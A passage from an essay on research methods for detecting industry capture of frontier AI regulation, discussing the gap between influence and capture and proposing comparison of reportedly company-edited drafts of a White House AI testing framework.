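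Even a perfectly designed study would establish influence but not capture, because capture also requires a result that harms the public. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has warned that agreement between a rule and one group's wishes doesn't prove capture. AI policy has no settled standard of harm, since Wei's interviewees named 14 different goals for regulation.

For frontier AI, comparing internal drafts is probably the most practical of these designs, because the drafts already exist. One candidate is the White House's unpublished testing framework, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly edited. A researcher who had the drafts from before and after those edits could see which changes officials accepted.
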